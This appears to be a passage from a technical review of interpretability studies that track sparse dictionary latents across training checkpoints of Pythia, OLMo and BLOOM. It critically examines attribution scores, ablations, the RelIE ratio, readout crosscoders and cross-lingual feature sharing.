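Latents 68813, 50159 and 69636 alternate as the largest contributor during training. Ge and colleagues take this as evidence that the model keeps revising how it performs the task by replacing one component with another.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied components larger than latents, searching each Pythia checkpoint for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that perform four simple tasks. Individual heads gained and lost roles during training, but the model's overall procedure for each task stayed the same. For example, heads that recognise the next item in a series became less prominent as training went on, but the model remained just as good at the task that relied on them.

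For latents, temporal splitting is another possible explanation. Latents 50159 and 69636 have nearly the same description, so splitting could explain the handover between them. Latent 68813 responds to a broader set of texts, so its replacement is more likely to reflect a real change in the model.

Splitting affects the induction results. Three of the top ten latents for that task (53542, 50712 and 46091) belong to the group of similar latents that Ge and colleagues identified when they studied splitting. Adding up the scores within the group would show the concept's importance at each checkpoint better than reading them individually.

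Attribution scores from very early checkpoints also need caution. Tigges and colleagues note that the circuits they found in checkpoints from before a model could perform a task were generally not meaningful. For example, if a checkpoint makes "is" and "are" about equally likely after any subject, it has little behaviour for a latent to explain.

### Removing the top latents and keeping only the top latents

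Attribution scores are estimates, so Ge and colleagues also ran two kinds of real ablation. One removed only the top *k* latents, which are necessary for the model's performance if removing them destroys it. The other kept only the top *k* latents, which are sufficient if performance survives. The researchers tested ten values of *k* from 1 to 500.

Tens of latents were generally enough in both tests across checkpoints. Even 500 latents are 0.5% of the dictionary. The result also held for agreement across a prepositional phrase in the two other Pythia-160M runs and the GPT-2 run.

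To compare checkpoints, it helps to express the result as a share of what the model can do at that point. Marks and colleagues define the faithfulness of a set of components $C$ as

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the full model's score, $m(C)$ is the score with only the set intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every component ablated. They ablate a component by replacing its activation with its average. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 latents and error terms from across the model accounted for most of its performance on agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

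Keeping or dropping the error term can change the result. If a researcher keeps it while removing latents, it may produce part of the behaviour that the remaining latents seem to explain. If the researcher drops it, performance may fall sharply for reasons unrelated to the selected latents. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model. It is safest to report the keep-only test both with and without the error term.

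For agreement across a prepositional phrase, Ge and colleagues compared removing or keeping the selected latents with doing the same to random sets, and the selected latents had a far greater effect. Random sets are a weak baseline because few of their latents are active. About 100 of 98,304 latents are active on a token, so 500 random latents include, on average, about one active latent every two tokens. Removing them does almost nothing, and keeping only them is close to removing everything. A harder and more informative baseline would draw random sets from latents that are active on the test sentences and whose contributions are similar in length to those of the selected latents.

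On indirect object identification, removing the top latents greatly reduced performance, but keeping only the top latents did not restore it. The model can do the task, since Tigges and colleagues found that all but the smallest Pythia models learn it to about the same level. The task requires several kinds of attention head, including some that copy the right name and some that suppress the repeated one.

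Ge and colleagues suggest that the latents that distinguish the two names are only part of what the task requires. The scoring method makes this likely, because it compares "Mary" with "John", so a latent that raises both names equally, such as one that signals that a name should come next, scores zero. Gradients also miss some interactions. If a head works only when two latents are active together, each latent's score depends on the other being present, and a ranking that includes only one of them will fail the keep-only test. The top latents for this task are therefore necessary but not sufficient, and a longer list chosen the same way might still omit something essential.

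### From answer tokens to the training loss

These experiments show that some latents matter for predicting one token per example: a verb after a noun phrase, a capital letter after random tokens, or a name at the end of a template sentence. Pretraining, however, lowers the average loss over every token of ordinary text. Ge and colleagues did not measure how much their emergent latents affect that average, and they acknowledge that their tasks are simple. A latent that scores zero on all of these tasks could still be very useful for predicting code or dates.

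The formulas need only a different output measure, the log-probability of the actual next token. A latent's activity on one token can also affect predictions further on, so the measure should include all later tokens in the passage. For a text of $T$ tokens, the latent's average contribution is

$$\overline{\text{attr}}_i^{\theta}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_i(x_t)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial f_i(x_t)}\sum_{s\ge t}\log P^{\theta}(x_{s+1}\mid x_{\le s})$$

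The attribution score estimates how much the loss at checkpoint $\theta$, in nats per token, would rise if the latent were missing. The unit is the same at every checkpoint, so researchers can plot the scores over training beside the decoder norms.

Marks and colleagues ran a similar test, using the negative log-probability of the next token in passages from the Pile as their metric and setting latents to zero instead of comparing paired inputs. But they examined only the fully trained Pythia-70M, and they analysed one automatically discovered group of similar contexts at a time.

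Averages over ordinary text can make rare latents look useless. A latent that is active on one token in 1,000 and lowers the loss by 0.5 nats each time lowers the average loss by only 0.0005 nats, so the average over active tokens is also worth reporting. A latent may also help on some tokens and hurt on others. The signed scores then cancel out, and the average absolute score is more informative. Actually setting a sample of latents to zero, including some with low scores, would show how far to trust the attribution estimates.

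Such a study could estimate the share of latents appearing around step 1,000 that help the model at that point. If a latent's norm rises before its attribution score does, the later layers may still be learning to use it, or the output weights may be lagging behind, as He and colleagues found early in training. Bayazit and colleagues' RelIE ratio similarly compares a latent's effects between checkpoints, but on grammatical tasks.

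### Preserving predictions and preserving activations

Another approach is to measure how much of a decomposition the model needs to keep making the same predictions. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, 2026) tested this on seven models, including three Pythia models and OLMo-1B, with eight checkpoints each. They fitted four standard matrix factorisations, rather than crosscoders, to the outputs of feed-forward blocks, separately at every checkpoint and layer.

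They then gave each component a weight between 0 and 1 and trained these weights, together called a mask, with a small penalty on their sum. They trained one mask to reproduce the activations and another to preserve the model's predictions, measured by the KL divergence from the original predictions. To test a mask, they inserted the masked reconstruction into the model and ran it on new text.

The mask for reconstruction kept 73.0% of the total possible weight, while the mask for predictions kept 6.6%. With the smaller mask, the KL divergence was about 2% of the model's original loss and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. But reconstruction was poor, with a normalised error of 0.959, where 1 is the error from always using the average activation.

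Bernas and colleagues explain how both can be true. If $\Delta$ is the error in the activation, the change in the predictions is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta^{\top}G\,\Delta\right]$$

where the matrix $G$ measures how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in each direction. A large error in a direction with little influence costs almost nothing. This is the same reason that a large decoder norm is weak evidence of use.

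The 6.6% figure is less impressive than it looks, though. A feed-forward block only adds to the residual stream, which carries everything from earlier layers past it. Bernas and colleagues also evaluated a single prediction per text. Much of the behaviour might have survived whatever they put in the block's place. In some cases the mask for predictions was effectively empty, with no component given a weight above one half:

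| Model | Weight kept for reconstruction | Weight kept for predictions | Empty prediction masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 84.2% | 46.6% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M | 75.2% | 22.9% | 1.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 64.9% | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| OLMo-1B | 20.8% | 0.6% | 21.4% |

The sparsity penalty also has the same strength for both targets, although reconstruction error and KL divergence are on different scales, and it isn't adjusted for the larger number of components in larger models. A different penalty would give different percentages. The prediction masks changed the model's predictions about twice as much as the reconstruction masks did, so the two sets of masks are not equally accurate. The comparison is therefore good evidence that prediction requires fewer components than reconstruction, but weak evidence of how many fewer.

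Ge and colleagues' keep-only test is stricter in one way, because they intervened on the residual stream, where no parallel path can carry the missing information past the chosen layer. But Bernas and colleagues used ordinary text instead of template sentences, and the two approaches would combine well. Bernas and colleagues' results don't show when any concept first appeared, because they fitted each checkpoint separately and didn't match components between checkpoints. They also have no results from before the turning point, because the earliest checkpoint they used for any Pythia model was step 1,000.

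A crosscoder would supply the missing identities. A researcher could train a mask over its latents at each checkpoint to find the smallest set that keeps the KL divergence below a fixed limit. The first checkpoint at which a latent enters this set would be a second kind of onset, based on when the model uses the latent instead of when the latent is first present. Redundant latents can replace each other in the set, so this onset would be reliable only if it stayed the same when the mask was retrained from a different initialization.

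## Comparing a latent's effect between checkpoints in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM

Bayazit and colleagues compared how much each latent affects a model's choice of verb form at different checkpoints. They conclude that models first rely on latents for particular words and endings, then on latents for broader grammatical categories. Their results clearly show that the influential latents change during training, but give weaker evidence that they become more abstract. In BLOOM, much of the overlap between languages late in training comes from latents they could not interpret.

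### The relative indirect effect

For each sentence, Bayazit and colleagues take the log-probability of the wrong verb form minus that of the right one. A latent's indirect effect (IE) is the change in this difference when the latent is set to zero, so it is positive if the latent was helping the model predict the right form.

The relative indirect effect, or RelIE, has the same form as RelDec but uses the absolute values of the effects instead of decoder norms. For latent $i$ and two checkpoints it is

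$$\text{RelIE}_i=\frac{|\text{IE}_i^{c_2}|}{|\text{IE}_i^{c_1}|+|\text{IE}_i^{c_2}|}$$

As with RelDec, low values point to the first checkpoint and high values to the second. For three checkpoints, RelIE is a list of three shares:

$$\text{RelIE}_i=\frac{\left(|\text{IE}_i^{c_1}|,\ |\text{IE}_i^{c_2}|,\ |\text{IE}_i^{c_3}|\right)}{|\text{IE}_i^{c_1}|+|\text{IE}_i^{c_2}|+|\text{IE}_i^{c_3}|}$$

If a latent's absolute effects are 0.3, 0.9 and 1.8, they add up to 3.0 and RelIE is [0.10, 0.30, 0.60].

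RelIE discards the size of the effects. Effects of 0.15, 0.45 and 0.90 would also give [0.10, 0.30, 0.60], although the latent matters half as much. RelIE also discards the sign, so a latent with effects of −0.9 and 0.9 gets 0.5 and looks equally useful at both checkpoints, even though it hurts at one and helps at the other. Losing the sign may be a problem in practice, because in OLMo at least one latent is among the five with the highest effects at 4 billion tokens and the five with the lowest at 3 trillion.

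RelIE also doesn't account for how well the model performs the task. If a later checkpoint is more confident and every latent's effect doubles, every two-checkpoint RelIE rises from 0.50 to 0.67, even though no latent has become more important relative to the others. Dividing each effect by the sum of all absolute effects at that checkpoint would correct for this.

Bayazit and colleagues average the effects over examples and set any average below 0.1 to zero. This removes noise but can turn small differences into exact zeros and ones. A latent with average effects of 0.08, 0.09 and 0.12 at three checkpoints would get shares of the total effect of [0, 0, 1], as if it had an effect only at the last checkpoint. Without the cutoff, the shares would be [0.28, 0.31, 0.41].

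It is unclear how they applied the cutoff. Latent 14228 in Pythia has a RelIE of [0.08, 0.15, 0.77]. If its smallest effect was at least 0.1, its largest must have been about 0.9 or more, yet the axis of the plot that includes this latent runs only from −0.20 to 0.05. That range also suggests that the strongest effects are negative, which by the definition above would mean that the most influential latents push the model towards the wrong verb, unless the plot uses the opposite sign. Anyone reusing RelIE should check the released code and report the signed effects alongside the ratios.

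### Choosing and describing the latents

Bayazit and colleagues tested Pythia and OLMo on 3,577 sentence beginnings from BLiMP. They tested BLOOM on MultiBLiMP in six languages and on 4,760 English and French examples from CLAMS, another agreement benchmark. At each checkpoint, they estimated every latent's effect with ten-step integrated gradients and kept the ten latents with the largest effects.

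The researchers then described each latent themselves, based on the training texts that activated it most strongly. They did this without seeing the RelIE values, which made their expectations about early and late latents less likely to influence the descriptions. For languages that none of them spoke natively, they used translation tools and checked the results with a native speaker.

They also rated how coherent and how complex each latent was, but the lists in the paper give only the descriptions. The claim that latents become more abstract therefore rests on the wording of a few dozen descriptions by people who knew the hypothesis. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut note in *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), a form that accompanies the paper, that the annotation results have no error statistics. Each list also comes from a single dictionary, so it's unknown whether training with another seed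 would produce similar latents.

The descriptions are also limited because the checkpoints share one code, so the texts that activate a latent don't show what an early checkpoint could recognise on its own. These texts also may not show what the latent does in the test sentences. For example, several of the influential latents respond most strongly to line breaks, but the BLiMP examples are the beginnings of single sentences.

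In comparisons of two checkpoints, a latent counts as specific to one of them if its RelIE is below 0.3 or above 0.7, the same arbitrary limits that Lindsey and colleagues used for decoder norms. The grouping is less consistent for three checkpoints, so the RelIE values are more informative than the group names. In BLOOM, for example, the paper assigns a latent at [0.45, 0.28, 0.26] to the first checkpoint alone but treats one at [0.48, 0.26, 0.26] as shared by all three.

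### Checking RelIE against ablation

To test RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues took the top ten latents for each BLiMP subtask, set them to zero one at a time and measured the actual effect at each of two checkpoints. They divided the absolute effect at the second checkpoint by that at the first, and computed the rank correlation of this ratio with RelIE and with RelDec. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the latents in the same order. The averages over the four subtasks were:

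| Model | Checkpoints, in training tokens | RelDec | RelIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128M, 1B | 0.710 | 0.957 |
| Pythia-1B | 1B, 4B | 0.870 | 0.937 |
| Pythia-1B | 4B, 286B | 0.781 | 0.942 |
| OLMo-1B | 2B, 4B | 0.925 | 0.971 |
| OLMo-1B | 4B, 33B | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| OLMo-1B | 33B, 3T | 0.797 | 0.932 |

For Pythia, RelIE averages 0.945 overall and RelDec averages 0.787. For OLMo, the paper reports averages of 0.952 and 0.843, but its individual results average 0.939 and 0.888. RelIE's lead in OLMo is therefore about 0.05 instead of 0.11, and RelDec did better in 4 of the 12 OLMo comparisons.

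Most of RelIE's advantage over RelDec follows from its definition. If $r$ is the ratio of a latent's two absolute effects, RelIE equals $r/(1+r)$, which increases with $r$. Ranking latents by RelIE is therefore the same as ranking them by $r$, and the correlation would be 1 if the gradient estimates were perfect. The correlation of 0.945 shows that the estimates agree well with real ablations, but not that RelIE captures something about training that RelDec misses.

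RelDec had no such advantage, so its results are surprisingly good. The attribution formula suggests why. Both checkpoints share the latent's activation, so the ratio of its effects depends only on the decoder norms and on the slopes $g$ of the output measure along the decoder vectors:

$$\frac{|\text{IE}^{c_2}|}{|\text{IE}^{c_1}|}\approx\frac{\lVert W_{\text{dec}}^{c_2}\rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{dec}}^{c_1}\rVert}\times\frac{|g^{c_2}|}{|g^{c_1}|}$$

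RelDec captures the ratio of norms but not the ratio of slopes, so it should work well only when the later layers use a latent's direction about equally at both checkpoints. Its lowest correlation, 0.316, comes from comparing Pythia at 128 million and 1 billion tokens on sentences such as "The granddaughters of every customer". This fits the explanation, because at 128 million tokens the model was still at chance on agreement and its slopes were probably small and erratic. But the correlation is based on only ten latents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so it is weak evidence.

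The test was also easier for RelDec than ordinary use would be, because the researchers tested only latents they had already selected for their effect on agreement. This excluded latents with a large norm and no effect, which RelDec would misjudge most. A fairer comparison would estimate RelIE on one set of sentences, such as those with irregular plurals, and use both measures to predict ablation results on a different set.

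### From word endings to plural nouns in Pythia

The dictionary for Pythia at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens provides the main evidence for growing abstraction. These are some of its most influential latents:

| Latent | What it responds to | RelIE at 1B, 4B and 286B |
|---|---|---|
| 1067 | The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | [0.53, 0.33, 0.15] |
| 4897 | Plural nouns in "-ists", such as "elitists" | [0.45, 0.41, 0.14] |
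| 3852 | "man" | [0.52, 0.01, 0.46] |
| 8318 | Regular plural nouns | [0.00, 0.99, 0.01] |
| 10523 | Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | [0.02, 0.68, 0.30] |
| 15323 | Plural nouns in technical text | [0.00, 0.00, 1.00] |
| 6746 | Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | [0.00, 0.18, 0.82] |
| 14623 | Prepositions | [0.00, 0.01, 0.99] |
| 13117 | Line breaks | [0.10, 0.08, 0.82] |

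The latents for single endings matter most at 1 billion tokens, and those for whole classes of noun later. In the dictionaries for pairs of checkpoints, the pattern appears as early as 128 million tokens, when two of the influential latents respond to the endings "-ese" and "-ara". By 4 billion tokens, latent 4050 in another dictionary responds to nouns that follow plural quantifiers such as "many" and "most".

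This order makes sense for subject-verb agreement, because a latent for "-ists" can help with only a few nouns, while one for regular plurals helps with most. A latent for prepositions could help the model recognise that "of every customer" does not contain the subject.

However, the change is less orderly than the examples suggest. The model already used a latent for regular plural nouns at 1 billion tokens (latent 3811 in the dictionary for the checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens). In the three-checkpoint dictionary, nine latents are specific to the final checkpoint, and only three of them have a clearly grammatical description. Three others respond to names, two respond to line breaks, and one has no description. Bayazit and colleagues count the named-entity latents as part of the shift towards higher-level functions, but a latent for first names is hardly more abstract than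 one for regular plurals.

Latent 3852 is harder to explain, because its effect nearly disappears at 4 billion tokens and then returns. A similar latent for "woman" has a RelIE of [0.55, 0.10, 0.34]. Around 4 billion tokens, the model may have temporarily stopped using these latents, or another latent may have taken over. The effect could also have changed sign between the first and last checkpoints and been close to zero in between. RelIE cannot distinguish these possibilities, but the signed effects could at least show whether the sign changed.

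### Turnover after accuracy levels off

Pythia's accuracy on the agreement tasks barely changes after 4 billion tokens, but the latents that contribute to it change. Among the top latents in the three-checkpoint dictionary, seven are specific to 4 billion tokens and nine to the final checkpoint. Only one latent is shared by only those two checkpoints, and it has no description. When Bayazit and colleagues plotted the top 100 latents, many more were shared between the two checkpoints, though each still had its own clusters. The turnover therefore seems to be greatest among the latents with the largest effects.

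This is good evidence that a model can change internally while its accuracy stays constant. The activation similarities that the team used to choose checkpoints also support this conclusion, and they don't depend on a dictionary. It is less clear how much of the turnover in latents comes from the model rather than the crosscoder. Both checkpoints have latents specific to them that respond to plural nouns, such as 8318 and 15323. The model may have replaced one representation with a narrower one, or the crosscoder may have split a lasting concept between two latents, and the paper reports no test to distinguish these explanations. The dictionary also reconstructs the final checkpoint least accurately, so it could be missing latents that matter there.

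Fewer latents have descriptions in the comparison where turnover matters most, between Pythia at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. There, 8 of the 17 listed latents have no description, compared with 5 of 18 and 3 of 18 in the two earlier comparisons. Any claim about which latents replaced which after accuracy levelled off therefore covers only about half of the influential latents.

### Surface patterns in OLMo

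The OLMo-1B comparison covers a longer span of training, with checkpoints at 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues again see a shift from simple patterns to grammatical ones. Latent 15717, which responds to plural nouns for people with particular jobs or attributes, has a RelIE of [0.00, 0.50, 0.50], and latent 13176, which responds to plural countable objects, has [0.00, 0.29, 0.71].

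They suggest that surface-level latents, such as those for line breaks and suffixes, may persist longer in OLMo than in Pythia. The lists give little support for this, because each contains three latents for line breaks. Two of the three in OLMo have a RelIE of [0.00, 0.00, 1.00], so they gained their influence only late in training. Only the third, latent 3515, had a substantial effect at all three checkpoints, with a RelIE of [0.25, 0.24, 0.51].

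OLMo also has an exception to the general order. Latent 15961 responds to nouns formed from other words with endings such as "-ance" and "-ion", and it has an effect only at the earliest of the three checkpoints. In Pythia, the similar latent 6746 matters most at the end. The two models had different training data, and the OLMo latent may depend more on the endings than on the grammatical category. Still, the timing differs between the models, so two models are not enough to establish a general sequence.

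The importance of line-break latents late in training could be a side effect of the very large activations that Delisle and Tan studied. One could check this by measuring how closely these latents align with the dominant direction and how active they are on the test sentences.

### Sharing between languages in BLOOM

In BLOOM-1B, the clearest shift from single-language latents to multilingual ones occurs between the checkpoints at 550 million and 6 billion tokens. Of the six latents specific to the earlier checkpoint, five respond mainly to one language, including two that respond to the French "et" ("and"). Eight latents are specific to the later checkpoint. Five of these have descriptions, and all five respond to several languages. For example, latent 9813 responds to words such as "who" and "that" in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish.

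From 6 billion tokens onwards, the evidence that shared latents replace single-language ones is more mixed. In the dictionary for the last three checkpoints, latent 12140, which responds to relative pronouns in the same five languages, matters about equally across all three, at [0.35, 0.32, 0.32]. Latent 7122, for the main verb in English, fades after 6 billion tokens, which is consistent with replacement. But latent 10388, for plural nouns in all six languages tested, fades just as much, at [0.83, 0.14, 0.03]. In the dictionary for the last two checkpoints, a latent for the English word "that" is still influential at the final one.

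Bayazit and colleagues also counted how many of the top ten latents each pair of languages shared. For agreement in number, the overlap among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese was moderate at 6 billion tokens, slightly lower at 55 billion and much higher at 341 billion. They interpret the late rise as a sign that the model had come to use shared grammatical patterns.

Nine latents specific to the final checkpoint appear in both of the separate lists for English and French. These latents have almost no effect earlier, so nearly all of them must be listed because they rank in the top ten at 341 billion tokens. The top tens for the two languages must therefore be almost identical at that checkpoint. Seven of the nine latents have no description, and the other two respond to punctuation or brackets. The model does use the same latents for both languages, but nobody has shown that these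 latents represent grammar. They could reflect something common to all sentences, such as where a sentence begins.

### Why Hindi and Arabic lag behind

Hindi and Arabic share fewer influential latents with the other languages. In the list for Hindi, 16 of the 18 latents respond mainly to Hindi, including some for markers of possession, negation and verbal aspect (whether an action is completed or habitual). The other two have no description and are among the nine that English and French share. Bayazit and colleagues attribute most of Hindi's overlap with other languages to punctuation and brackets.

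They offer several explanations. Hindi has a different script and a more complex system of agreement, in which the verb sometimes agrees with the object instead of the subject. It also made up only about 2% of the training data, compared with 15% for French. Arabic, at 5%, shares more latents than Hindi in the dictionary for the checkpoints at 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, even though Hindi, unlike Arabic, is related to the European languages. This is consistent with an effect of the amount of data, but comparing two languages can't separate that effect from those of script and grammar. Hindi's small share of the crosscoder's own training text could also contribute.

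Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) found a similar divide without using a dictionary in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*. For each of 200 word meanings, they measured how well each neuron in BLOOM-560M predicted whether a sentence contained that meaning, then compared the scores between languages. Across languages, the same neurons were only weakly associated with the same meanings at step 1,000, but much more strongly by step 400,000. Riemenschneider and Frank confirmed their main findings on the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM.

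The strongest division was between languages with and without the Latin script, but four South Indian languages (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) were highly similar despite their different scripts, so sharing doesn't require a common script. Riemenschneider and Frank also found that changing neurons identified from Spanish text could make the model write English text with the same meaning. This is stronger evidence of shared concepts than the overlap in Bayazit and colleagues' top-ten lists, though it concerns word meanings rather than grammatical agreement.

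Bayazit and colleagues' three checkpoints are too few to show whether sharing increases steadily. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) examined eight checkpoints of the same BLOOM-1B model. For each language, Wang and colleagues identified the 50 neurons most informative about a grammatical property, such as number or gender, and measured the overlap between languages. The overlap almost vanished around step 400,000 and then recovered. The model also became worse at English around that step, so the cause could be a temporary training problem or a faulty checkpoint, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Step 400,000 corresponds to about 220 billion tokens, which falls between the last two checkpoints in Bayazit and colleagues' dictionary. Their results would therefore look the same whether sharing grew steadily over that period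 or collapsed and recovered.

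## Fitting the dictionary to the output weights instead of activations

Attribution scores depend on the model's output, which is produced in the last step by the unembedding, or readout. This matrix turns the final hidden state into a score (a logit) for every vocabulary token, and the model is still learning it during pretraining. He and colleagues fitted joint dictionaries to the readout itself, using 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M, Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B. Their results matter for activation crosscoders too, because a latent's history can depend heavily on which checkpoints share the dictionary, and an informative latent can have an attribution score near zero early in training.

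### One row per token

The readout has one row of weights for each token. The logit of token $v$ is the dot product of the hidden state $h$ and the token's row $w_v$. If the hidden state changes by $u$ and the row by $r$ between two checkpoints, then

$$\text{change in logit}=u\cdot w_v+h\cdot r+u\cdot r$$

The first term comes from the change in the hidden state, the second from the change in the readout, and the third from both changing together. If the logit for "are" rises, the logit alone doesn't show which term is responsible.

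He et al. call their method parameter-trajectory crosscoding. Its input is one vocabulary token's row of the output weights at every checkpoint, whereas an activation crosscoder's input is one token in one sentence, seen at every checkpoint. The method keeps the shared code, the separate decoders, and the gate and penalty that Ge et al. designed. A latent stands for a group of tokens whose rows share a direction. In the Pythia-160M dictionary, the average latent is active on about 590 of the 50,304 tokens at any one checkpoint. For a given hidden state, the decoder norm determines how far the latent moves those tokens' logits.

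Before fitting, they subtract the average row from each checkpoint's output weight matrix and scale what remains to a common size. The average row grows during training, but it adds the same amount to every logit, so it doesn't affect the predictions.

The method needs no text. Pythia-160M's output weights at 32 checkpoints contain about 1.2 billion numbers, or 2.5 GB at 16 bits each, compared with 39 TB for the activations of 800 million tokens. Each token's row also counts equally in the dictionary's loss, so a rare token influences the dictionary as much as "the" does. This could affect the features' histories across checkpoints. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) reports that the input vectors of rare words in Pythia-12B keep some resemblance to their random starting values. Output rows may keep less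 of this resemblance, because each training step adjusts all of them, not only those of tokens in the batch.

### How well the dictionaries fit

The main dictionaries explain between 81% and 92% of the variance, and none has dead latents:

| Model | Latents | Explained variance | L0 | Share of latents active per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 24,576 | 0.920 | 286 | 1.17% |
| Pythia-1B | 24,576 | 0.861 | 517 | 2.10% |
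| Pythia-6.9B | 32,768 | 0.808 | 742 | 2.26% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32,768 | 0.853 | 558 | 1.70% |

These scores are less impressive than the same scores would be for activations, because they were measured on the rows used to fit the dictionaries. The dictionaries are also very large for the amount of data. The one for Pythia-160M has 1.21 billion parameters to describe 1.24 billion numbers, and the one for Pythia-6.9B has more parameters than numbers to describe.

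A stricter test is to replace the real readout with its reconstruction. At the final checkpoints of Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, doing so changes the most likely next token about 30% of the time and raises the loss by 0.23 and 0.35 nats, respectively. The reconstructions are least reliable before step 2,000, the period that matters most for the paper's conclusions.

He and colleagues also tested eight Pythia checkpoints that they had left out of the fit. For each, they interpolated an encoder and a decoder from the two nearest fitted checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, explained variance stayed within 0.011 of its value for a fitted checkpoint. But all eight come from step 10,000 or later, so there is no such test for the early period. In the later period, the weights change so smoothly that interpolating the raw weights worked even better.

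In Pythia-1B, the interpolation went wrong only on either side of step 116,000, whose released readout seems to be faulty. Hidden states from step 47,000 give a loss of 2.50 nats with the readout from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000, and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. The step 116,000 checkpoint is among the usual 32, so anyone measuring Pythia-1B's outputs should check that no result depends on it.

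The comparison with separate SAEs used Pythia-160M and dictionaries of 8,192 latents. The joint dictionary explained 0.776 of the variance with about 204 active latents per row, while the 32 SAEs explained between 0.729 and 0.824 with 925 to 1,150. The joint dictionary is much sparser at similar accuracy, but the comparison is uneven because the SAEs had a third as many passes over the vocabulary and the joint encoder reads each row at all 32 checkpoints.

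The released collection, *Parameter-trajectory crosscoders for vocabulary readout evolution*, includes a dictionary of the same width fitted to only 16 checkpoints. It explains 77.3% of the variance with 216 active latents, so halving the number of checkpoints hardly changed the fit.

### When the readout reorganizes

To find when the readout changes most, He and colleagues combined six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints, including changes in the decoder norms, rotation of the decoder vectors, and turnover among the latents with the largest norms. The combined score is high only where all six are high. To see how often that would happen by chance, they recalculated the score 200 times, each time shifting each measure in time by a random amount.

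In all three Pythia models, the highest-scoring window runs from step 512 to about step 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of training. The *p*-value is 0.005 for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, the lowest possible with 200 shifts, and 0.04 for Pythia-6.9B. The window's exact start and end steps mean little because every candidate window covers a threefold range of steps and starts at a saved checkpoint.

The evidence for OLMo-2-7B is weaker. Its best window runs from step 9,000 to step 28,000, about 1–3% of its main training stage, but with *p* = 0.12 the alignment could be due to chance. When the team resampled the latents 400 times, the same window was best 399 times, which shows that its position is stable but not that the alignment is statistically significant.

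Two measurements that don't use a dictionary support an early reorganization in Pythia. The main directions of the readout move most just before the window, between steps 128 and 512. Linear probes were also trained on the rows of Pythia-160M's readout to recognise 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals. Their median accuracy rose from 50% to 87% over pretraining, and 33 of the 35 categories had their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. When the researchers kept variants such as "dog" and "Dog" from appearing in both the training and test sets, the final median accuracy was 84% and the timing of the gains stayed the same.

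Papadimitriou and Prince found slower development in Pythia-12B. They compared distances between word vectors with human judgments of how similar the words are, and agreement approached its final level within 10,000 steps. This may be because broad categories form before finer similarities do.

### The refit that starts at step 256

In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24.1% of latents are early-decaying, meaning that their decoder norms are high at first and much lower later. The dictionary for OLMo-2-7B has almost none. This could reflect a difference in how the two models develop or in the first checkpoint studied, which is the untrained model for Pythia and step 150 for OLMo-2-7B. He et al. therefore fitted another dictionary to Pythia-1B, again with 32 checkpoints, but starting at step 256. The share of early-decaying latents fell to 0.02%.

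A history that starts at step 256 leaves out the first peak, which could change how a latent is classified. To test whether this explains the difference, they removed the steps before 256 from the original dictionary's histories and classified them again. The share of fading latents was 25.4%. Over the same period of the same model's training, a quarter of latents therefore fade in one dictionary and practically none in the other, and the dictionaries differ only in the set of checkpoints used to fit them.

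Some of the decline remains. In the refit, 91% of latents have their largest norm at the first checkpoint, but their norms never fall below half that value. The classification rules count most such latents as persistent, so the difference between 24.1% and 0.02% looks larger than the change in the curves.

The likely cause is the weight of the earliest checkpoints in the loss. Nine of the original 32 come before step 256. The readout hardly changes over most of that period, so nine of the reconstruction errors are for nearly the same random matrix. Latents that describe its random pattern lower all nine errors, and they fade when training overwrites the pattern. Without those checkpoints, such latents lower the loss much less. The refit also gave more weight to late training, because Pythia has only 11 public checkpoints between steps 256 and 9,000. At least 21 of the refit's 32 checkpoints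 must therefore come from step 10,000 or later, compared with 12 in the original.

A poor fit is unlikely to be the explanation. *Parameter-trajectory crosscoders for vocabulary readout evolution* lists a "matched-window" dictionary for Pythia-1B that is probably this refit. That dictionary explains slightly more variance than the main one (0.884 against 0.861) with about half as many active latents.

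A decoder-norm history therefore depends on the choice of checkpoints as well as on the model. This is probably also true of activation crosscoders, because they use the same kind of loss. The initialization latents that Ge and colleagues found also start strong and fade, and their dictionary includes the same nine checkpoints. Refitting their dictionary on checkpoints from step 256 onward would show how many latents still fade. Until someone does this, the share of latents that training "discards" is unreliable, and so are comparisons of that share between models whose checkpoints start at different points.

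The share of persistent latents also depends on the sparsity weight. Among Pythia-160M dictionaries with 8,192 latents, raising the weight from 0.4 to 1.8 increased the share from 1% to 83%. The reorganization window was much more stable and was the same in 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries. But all 21 used the same 32 checkpoints, so this doesn't test whether the window would stay the same with a different starting point.

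### What hidden states encode before the output shows it

Suppose the final hidden state has a component of +3 in some direction after a plural subject and −3 after a singular one. A linear probe can learn this direction from labelled examples and classify every sentence correctly. But the margin between the logits for "are" and "is" is the dot product of the hidden state with the difference between those tokens' rows in the output weights. If that difference is at right angles to the direction, the component adds nothing to the margin. If the difference gains a component of 0.5 in that direction later in training, the +3 component adds 1.5 to the margin in favour of "are".

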